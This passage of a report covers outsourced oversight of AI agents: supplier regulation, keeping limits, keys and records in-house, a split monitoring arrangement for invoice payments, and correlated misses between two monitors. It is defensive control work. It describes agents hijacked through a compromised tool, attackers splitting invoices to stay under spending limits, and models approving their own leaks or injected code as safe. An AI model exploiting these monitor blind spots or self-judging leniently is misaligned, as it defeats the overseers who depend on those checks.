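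The list has only nineteen suppliers, whereas EIOPA (2023) counted about 15,000 IT suppliers directly serving a sample of around 1,600 financial firms, about 9,000 of which supported critical or important functions. The list may still cover a large part of the risk, because spending is much more concentrated. The ECB found that half of the budget for critical external contracts goes to only 30 suppliers. A young monitoring company is much more likely to be among the thousands of suppliers not on the list, even if its bank customers depend on it heavily.

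### Rules elsewhere

The 2023 American guidance covers the same stages as DORA, from planning and checking a supplier to ending the contract. It is less rigid because it describes contract terms for a bank to consider and expects more care with riskier services. US banking agencies can also examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks.

Britain's regime for critical third parties resembles DORA's direct supervision. The financial regulators' rules took effect in January 2025 and apply to any supplier that the Treasury designates because its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A monitoring specialist is unlikely to meet that test soon. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in Parliament in November 2025, is more relevant because it would apply whether or not the customer is a bank. As introduced, it would require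 medium and large managed service providers to secure their systems and report serious incidents.

In Singapore, banks have had binding rules on outsourcing since December 2024. The Monetary Authority of Singapore also consulted on third-party risk in 2026, but a consultation isn't binding until it leads to final rules. The Basel principles don't bind banks directly either, but national supervisors use them when writing rules, so they are a good indication of what banks in many countries can expect.

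The EU's NIS2 Directive, which each member state implements through national law, puts duties on the vendor itself. It covers managed security service providers, along with organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. These providers must manage the risks to their own systems, including risks from their suppliers. They must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Fines for the most important organisations can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

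A company whose analysts watch a customer's agents and respond to alerts should clearly fall under NIS2. A company whose software only returns verdicts may not, because the definition requires the provider to help manage or operate the customer's systems. NIS2 requires vendors to protect their systems from attack but does not require their products to work well, so a vendor that complies with NIS2 could still sell a monitor that misses most harmful payments.

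### Who must do the human overseeing under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act regulates the AI system rather than the supplier relationship. Some of its duties fall on the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, but most of these apply only if the system is high-risk. AI agents are not automatically high-risk, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not paying invoices, so it would cover an agent that decides on personal loans but probably not the bank's payment agents.

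The monitor could be classed as high-risk in some workplaces. The list of high-risk systems includes those for monitoring and evaluating workers, and a monitor for coding agents also records what developers ask those agents to do. An employer that wants to use these records to judge its developers should take legal advice first.

The EU AI Act requires the deployer of a high-risk system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An AI monitor can't fill this role because the overseers have to be human. But the Act doesn't require them to be employees, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A contractor's analysts can therefore apparently do the overseeing if they meet the same conditions, though the deployer still has the legal duty.

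In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, which reports on a three-day workshop of 30 experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) argue that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for passing problems on. Authority will often be the difficult condition for a contractor to meet. An outside analyst who reviews loan refusals would need to see the applicant's data and the agent's intermediate steps, and be able to hold or reverse the decision. An analyst who can only email the bank's lending team lacks that power and would be better described as an adviser.

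Jenkins and colleagues also warn that another company may control the logs an overseer needs. The Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but only those under their control. If only the vendor holds the records of an agent's actions, the bank may have none to show a regulator. The bank can avoid this with a contract that requires the vendor to send it a copy.

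None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, and the member states' governments gave final approval to the delay on 29 June 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit decisions, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A bank that signs a three-year monitoring contract today should cover these duties in the contract, because they will start during its term.

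### What do the rules achieve?

The clearest gain is that customers can demand more from vendors. A bank can insist on audits, numerical targets and a transition period, and tell the vendor that the law requires them. The registers also gave supervisors the information they needed to identify the suppliers the financial sector depends on.

The rules have done less to show that banks could leave those suppliers. The ECB found that 82% of the critical functions that large euro-area banks had outsourced to external companies at the end of 2023 were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier, up from 80% a year earlier. Of that 82%, 95% would also be difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. About 78% of these functions (0.95 × 82%) would therefore be hard both to move and to bring back. The detailed analysis, ECB (2025), is slightly more encouraging, because the share that banks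 called impossible to replace fell from 12.5% to 8.6%, while the share they called difficult rose from 67.2% to 73.7%.

These are the banks' own ratings, and the ECB weights them by budget, so large contracts count for more than small ones. The figures predate DORA, so they can't show whether it has helped. An agent monitor should be easier to replace than most of these services, though the cloud services and AI models it relies on may not be.

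Contracts did not always comply before DORA either. Morgan Lewis' *Outsourcing and its risks are a top priority* (2024) describes an ECB review in which banks reported that 12% of contracts did not comply with the existing guidelines. The law firm notes that the true figure probably differs because the banks supplied it themselves. According to Mitratech's *What the First DORA Incident Report Establishes About Concentration Risk*, nobody had audited 60% of the non-compliant contracts in the previous three years. Mitratech sells compliance software, so it has an interest in stressing such gaps.

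Questionnaires and certificates show little about how a service performs from day to day. A typical questionnaire asks whether the vendor tests its updates before release. CrowdStrike could truthfully have answered yes before its July 2024 outage, yet the faulty file passed its validation checks. A certificate can show that a vendor controls who logs in to its systems, but not how many harmful actions its monitor caught last month.

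Documents also go out of date. Jenkins and colleagues cite research showing that documentation often stops matching the software it describes, and they expect this to be worse for agents, which change whenever someone updates them or connects a new tool. They call for rules on when a single certification is enough and when a system needs continuous checks. A yearly certificate is not enough for a monitor whose vendor can replace the model at any time.

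Even forms that supervisors design themselves can yield poor information. In the first year of incident reports to the European Supervisory Authorities, firms reported no costs for almost 40% of major incidents and less than €1,000 for about another 10%. The authorities suspect that many firms filled in the form incorrectly, because staff time spent on an incident should count as a cost. Some firms entered a date in the field for money recovered. The authorities expect automatic checks to improve the data, and the first year is a poor basis for judging the whole system. But these reports suggest that a supervisor would find it hard to tell from a bank's paperwork whether the bank's monitor works.

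The best use of these rules may be to get better evidence. A bank can use its audit rights to run its own test set and write the results into its performance targets. DORA allows this but doesn't clearly require it, so a bank that only wants to satisfy its supervisor could rely on the questionnaire alone.

### Who is left out?

DORA protects only customers that are financial firms, and not all of those. It exempts small and medium-sized insurance brokers and very small pension schemes. Some small investment and payment firms follow simplified rules for managing IT risk. A property company or law firm that lets an AI agent pay out clients' money usually gets none of DORA's contract rights, although a single wrong payment could harm it more than it would harm a bank. If the company or law firm is in a sector that NIS2 covers, it must manage security risks from its suppliers, but NIS2 gives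 it no comparable list of contract terms.

EU data protection law fills a little of this gap. A vendor that handles personal data for a customer must allow audits and get permission before using subcontractors for that data, whatever the customer's industry. These rights concern how the vendor treats the data, so they wouldn't help a customer find out why the monitor approved a fraudulent payment.

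Small vendors also receive less scrutiny. NIS2 generally exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in yearly turnover or assets, which could include a start-up whose monitor checks millions of actions a day. The European Supervisory Authorities have said that suppliers outside the critical list deserve attention too. For now, the financial firms that use these suppliers have to provide most of that attention.

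Companies outside finance may still benefit indirectly. Morrison Foerster expects regulated customers to ask their suppliers of critical services for information and contract changes. A vendor that has already agreed to audits and recall targets for a bank can offer a property company the same terms at little extra cost, but the company will have to know to ask for them.

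## Which parts of oversight should a customer keep?

A customer can buy some parts of oversight and keep others. The parts are hard limits on what an agent may do, the enforcement point, the keys to other systems, the records, the judgement of unclear actions, human review, and the power to shut agents down. A vendor's expertise matters most for judging unclear actions and less for the other parts. A vendor that holds those other parts can also do more harm than one that only gives wrong verdicts.

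### Hard limits, keys and the enforcement point

Regardless of context, a hard limit blocks certain actions, such as any payment above $5,000 that no person has approved. It needs no AI model or session history, so a customer loses no accuracy by applying it locally. If only the vendor holds the limits, an outage can suspend them and an intruder at the vendor can loosen them. The main drawback of keeping the limits in-house is upkeep. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring. Similarly, somebody has to revise a spending limit when the company starts buying from a more expensive supplier.

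Limits on permissions can stop an attack that a monitor might miss. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes an imaginary procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, gains the agent's access, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the agent's identity is genuine. If the agent had no permission to edit contracts, the attacker could not change them through it.

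The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Paying invoices is hardly such a task, so a company that uses agents for it should limit what they can do to reduce the possible damage.

If the vendor holds the key to the payment system, a breach at the vendor puts the company's money at risk. A customer that keeps its own keys needs secure storage and someone to replace the keys regularly. Errico suggests issuing a narrow key for each action instead of one that always works. Where the payment system supports this, a stolen key might work for only one payment of a fixed amount.

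Whoever controls the enforcement point decides whether a "block" has any effect. When an agent runs on another company's platform, the customer must trust the platform to send every action for checking. But the customer often controls the tools the agent calls, and Errico recommends adding a check there if the platform offers none. For example, the customer could put its own check in front of its payment system and refuse payments that arrive any other way. It would have to maintain that check, and payments would stop whenever the check failed.

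### Records, people and the off switch

A customer without its own records can't check the vendor's work, reconstruct a loss or easily move to another vendor. Storing records is cheap, but collecting complete ones takes effort. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency lists the prompts that agents create, and the inputs and outputs throughout a workflow, among the information to capture. The cyber agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs, because a hijacked agent could use it to erase the evidence. The enforcement point is a good place to create the record, since it handles both the request and the verdict.

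If the vendor's analysts review doubtful actions, they may not know things the customer's own staff would, such as whether the company really ordered 40 laptops. In-house review takes staff time, though, so it is best to ask people about few decisions and give them enough information to judge each one. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans presented for their approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people engage more with a whole plan than with a stream of single commands. The gap doesn't measure how well they spot danger, since users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

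A vendor with the power to shut agents down can act while the customer's staff are asleep. The customer still needs its own off switch, because the vendor's console may be unavailable or under an attacker's control. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) included ways to interrupt or halt agents in its advice on controlling them. Cancelling an agent's access keys is a simple way to halt it, even if its software has stopped responding. The customer must know beforehand which tasks this would leave half finished.

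### Judging unclear actions

Judging unclear actions is usually the best part of oversight to buy. A customer that outsources it loses control over when the model or threshold changes, and has to show the vendor some of its data. Keeping it in-house requires a model, a set of test cases and someone to maintain both.

tianpan.co recommends buying broad checks for common harms and building narrow ones where a failure would be serious, such as checks on whether a tool call is authorised. It also warns against leaving an in-house check to the team that writes the agent's prompts. That team tends to test ordinary cases, while a monitor matters most in rare ones. It may also edit the check after each complaint until nobody knows what policy the check enforces. The post offers no data on how often this happens, but giving the check a separate owner and test set is a sensible precaution.

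The table shows who usually holds each part in four arrangements. In a split arrangement, the customer buys the verdicts and keeps most of the rest.

| Part | Full outsourcing | Vendor software run by the customer | Split arrangement | Full in-house work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limits | Vendor | Customer, through the vendor's software | Customer | Customer |
| Enforcement point | Vendor or agent platform | Customer, through the vendor's software | Customer | Customer |
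| Keys | Often vendor | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Records | Vendor | Customer | Customer, with some copies at the vendor | Customer |
| Unclear actions | Vendor | Vendor's software | Vendor, with a local fallback | Customer |
| Human review | Vendor's analysts | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Shutdown | Vendor | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Main burden | Dependence on the vendor | Running and updating the software | Keeping local rules current | Building and testing everything |

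### A split arrangement for paying invoices

Suppose a company's agent pays about 100 invoices a day, averaging $400 each. The agent has no key to the bank account. It sends each proposed payment to a small program on the company's own systems, which holds the key and works as follows:

1. The program passes a payment to a person if it exceeds $5,000, would take the day's total above $50,000, or goes to bank details that the supplier has recently changed.
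2. It sends every other payment to the vendor's hosted monitor, with the invoice, the matching purchase order and the supplier's payment history. It replaces the account numbers with labels.
3. If the answer is "allow", the program makes the payment. If the answer is "block", a person reviews it.
4. If no answer arrives, the program retries once and then puts the payment in a queue. On the day a bill is due, a local rule can release up to $1,000 to a supplier that the company has already paid at the same account. A person decides on the rest.
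5. The program records the request, the verdict, the settings in force and the result, in a place that neither the agent nor the vendor can edit.

The vendor's "allow" can't override the local limits. Even if an attacker controlled the monitor, a forged invoice for $5 million would still go to a person for approval, but one for $4,000 from a new supplier could get through if the monitor missed it. If the monitor approved everything for five working days, the company could lose at most $250,000 in payments that no person had approved. An attacker who knew the limits could send many small invoices, so the limit on the daily total matters as well as the limit on each payment.

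The company could also cope with a long outage. Reviewing all 100 daily invoices by hand, at two minutes each, would take one person 3 hours and 20 minutes a day, which would be tedious but possible for a week or two. A company with 10,000 invoices a day would need a second automated monitor or a much broader local rule.

### Does a second monitor help?

A customer can send each action to two monitors and block it if either flags it. Suppose each monitor misses 7% of harmful actions, roughly the rate in Apollo's test of Watcher Live. If their errors are independent, about 0.5% of harmful actions will get past both (0.07 × 0.07). The actual share is often higher, because an attack that evades one monitor is more likely to evade the other.

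Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If two monitors have miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

With two miss rates of 7% and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.0049 + 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.93, or about 3.7%.

| Correlation between errors | Harmful actions that both miss |
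|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 0.5% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% |
| 0.39 | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 3.7% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 7% |

Research on AI models suggests that the middle rows are more realistic than the first. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and found an average correlation of 0.39. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured 0.38 on a hard set of questions and 0.46 on an easier mixture. Correlation can be higher in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three developers, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Forecasting errors vary in size, so the 0.77 shouldn't be used in a formula for hits and misses.

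Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. These percentages don't transfer directly to monitors that answer only "allow" or "block", because two such monitors that are both wrong must give the same answer, but they are still evidence that the errors have common causes.

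Shared errors limit the benefit of voting. In the test on Colombian law, the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Kohli calculates that nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 provide as much information as about two independent ones (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39)). Larger groups may do even worse than such calculations predict. Chen found that 67 models all failed the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about 2.5 times the share predicted from the correlations between pairs.

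If either of two monitors can block an action on its own, adding the second can only reduce the number of misses, but it can also add false blocks. If each monitor wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless actions, the pair blocks between 0.1% and 0.2%. For a company with 100,000 calls a day, that could mean 200 false blocks instead of 100. The customer should therefore compare adding a second monitor with the cheaper option of making the first one stricter.

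Replacing the first monitor may also be better than adding a second. If the second monitor misses 3% and the correlation is 0.5, the pair misses about 2.4%. The customer would get most of that improvement by using the second monitor alone.

Choosing models from different developers is a sensible start, but the models may still make the same mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims by reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another reading method, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the models came from different families.

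None of these studies tested agent monitors, so a customer should measure how often its own two monitors miss the same cases. In a test of 300 harmful cases, two monitors that each miss 7% would both miss only one or two cases if their misses were independent, but about 11 if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

People can share a monitor's blind spots too. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands. The testers stopped only 6 of them (about 5%), less than half their rate across all the commands. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest a hurried person adds little protection where the monitor is weakest. A spending limit would probably add more because it doesn't depend on whether an invoice looks convincing.

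### When the agent and monitor share a model

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how models judge their own actions. Ten models were shown the same action in different formats, including one where it appeared in a fresh conversation as something to assess and another where it appeared as something the model had just done. Models often rated the action as safer in the second format. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's hidden instructions. In a simulated office, a Claude model sometimes rated leaks of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, and 0 when it had just made the leak.

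The bias came mainly from the conversation format. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect if the code appeared in a new conversation. A hosted monitor normally receives each action in a separate request, so it should avoid most of this bias even if it uses the same model as the agent. The bias remains if a customer asks the agent to check itself in the same conversation.

Khullar and colleagues also found that the bias was weak or absent when models judged actions that another model or a person had produced. A test on a fixed set of recorded actions can therefore make a self-checking agent look safer than it is. The customer should also test the agent on actions it has just proposed, and planted tests can do this.

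A monitor built on the same model as the agent can share its blind spots, even in a fresh conversation. A cleverly worded invoice that persuades the agent may also persuade the monitor. Apollo Research launched Watcher Live with one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model, so whether it checked Codex or Claude Code, one stage used a model from the agent's developer. Unless a fixed rule applies, Watcher blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so a blind spot in either can let a harmful action through. Customers can choose other models, but they should test the new combination because a less similar model may also be less accurate.

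### Rehearsing an exit

Some financial firms must test their plans for leaving a vendor, but any customer can learn from such a test. The company that pays invoices could first export its rules, settings and records and check that another product can use them. It would then send copies of its requests to the replacement for a few weeks while still acting on the old monitor's verdicts. Staff would examine the cases where the verdicts differed. They would also run labelled test cases, since both monitors can give the same wrong answer.

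The company would then move a small share of payments to the replacement and block all connections to the old vendor for a day. This can reveal forgotten dependencies, such as an alert that only the old vendor sends. Finally, staff would practice switching back, which they would need to do if a real replacement failed.

Payments in progress are the most dangerous part of a switch, because repeating one may send the money twice. The simulation by Waghmare and Sufi tested four policies on 50 variations of each of 12 scripted fault scenarios, for 2,400 episodes in total. The policy that retried every failure with another supplier duplicated the action in all 50 cases where the first supplier had acted but its reply was lost.

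Under a more cautious policy, the software stopped when it couldn't determine whether the supplier had acted. This policy caused no duplicates across suppliers, but it also completed none of the 50 cases where the first supplier timed out without acting. The policy that retried everything completed all 50 safely. The software couldn't use the timeout alone to distinguish these cases from ones where the supplier had acted but its reply was lost. Waghmare and Sufi tested tool suppliers with synthetic requests and did not test monitors or AI models. Their results show how duplicates can arise, but not how often they would arise in a real exit.

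They also forced the software to stop and restart in 60 episodes. It eventually reported success in all 60, but had duplicated the action in 25. For the invoice agent, a "paid" message therefore doesn't show that the invoice was paid only once. The local program should give each payment a unique number, save it where a restart can't erase it, and check with the original payment service before trying another service. The original service must also recognise a repeated number, or a retry there could pay twice.

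A rehearsal can produce a reassuring report without testing much. Waghmare and Sufi's software accepted a record of a supplier change that contained no test cases, because no case had failed. They also caution that the length of a drill does not show how long a real exit takes. Redirecting requests might take an hour, while agreeing a contract with the new vendor and reviewing its security take much longer. The customer should time each step and arrange for the old service to continue until they are all finished.

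### The burden of keeping parts

Small organisations may not have anyone to build or maintain a local program. tianpan.co estimates that saved verdicts, regular tests and a written fallback take about two engineer-weeks to set up, which is modest for a software company but a lot for a dentist's office. A small firm can start with controls that need no programming. Many business bank accounts, for example, offer daily limits, lists of approved recipients and a second person's approval for large payments. With these in place, buying the rest of its oversight as a complete service may be safer than running a neglected system in-house.

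The parts of oversight that a customer runs itself can also fail. If the company's payment program works 99% of the time, it is down for about 7 hours in 30 days, ten times as long as a vendor with 99.9% availability. A mistyped limit could stop every payment or allow one that is far too large. An employee or a hijacked agent with access to the program could change its rules. Errico advises protecting any such system as critical infrastructure, because an attacker who controls it can defeat all its checks. The customer therefore has to test its own limits and fallback as carefully as it tests the vendor.

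Added layers also take time, depending on where they run. Waghmare and Sufi's software took about 0.4 milliseconds to check a small transaction on a single computer and save a record to disk. A hosted monitor that takes half a second is more than 1,000 times slower. Running a second one after the first would add another 100 seconds over a coding agent's 200 calls. Querying both at once avoids most of that delay, though the agent must wait for the slower response and either monitor can time out. A second monitor is easier to justify for payments than for every command a coding agent runs, because an invoice due next month can easily wait an extra second.
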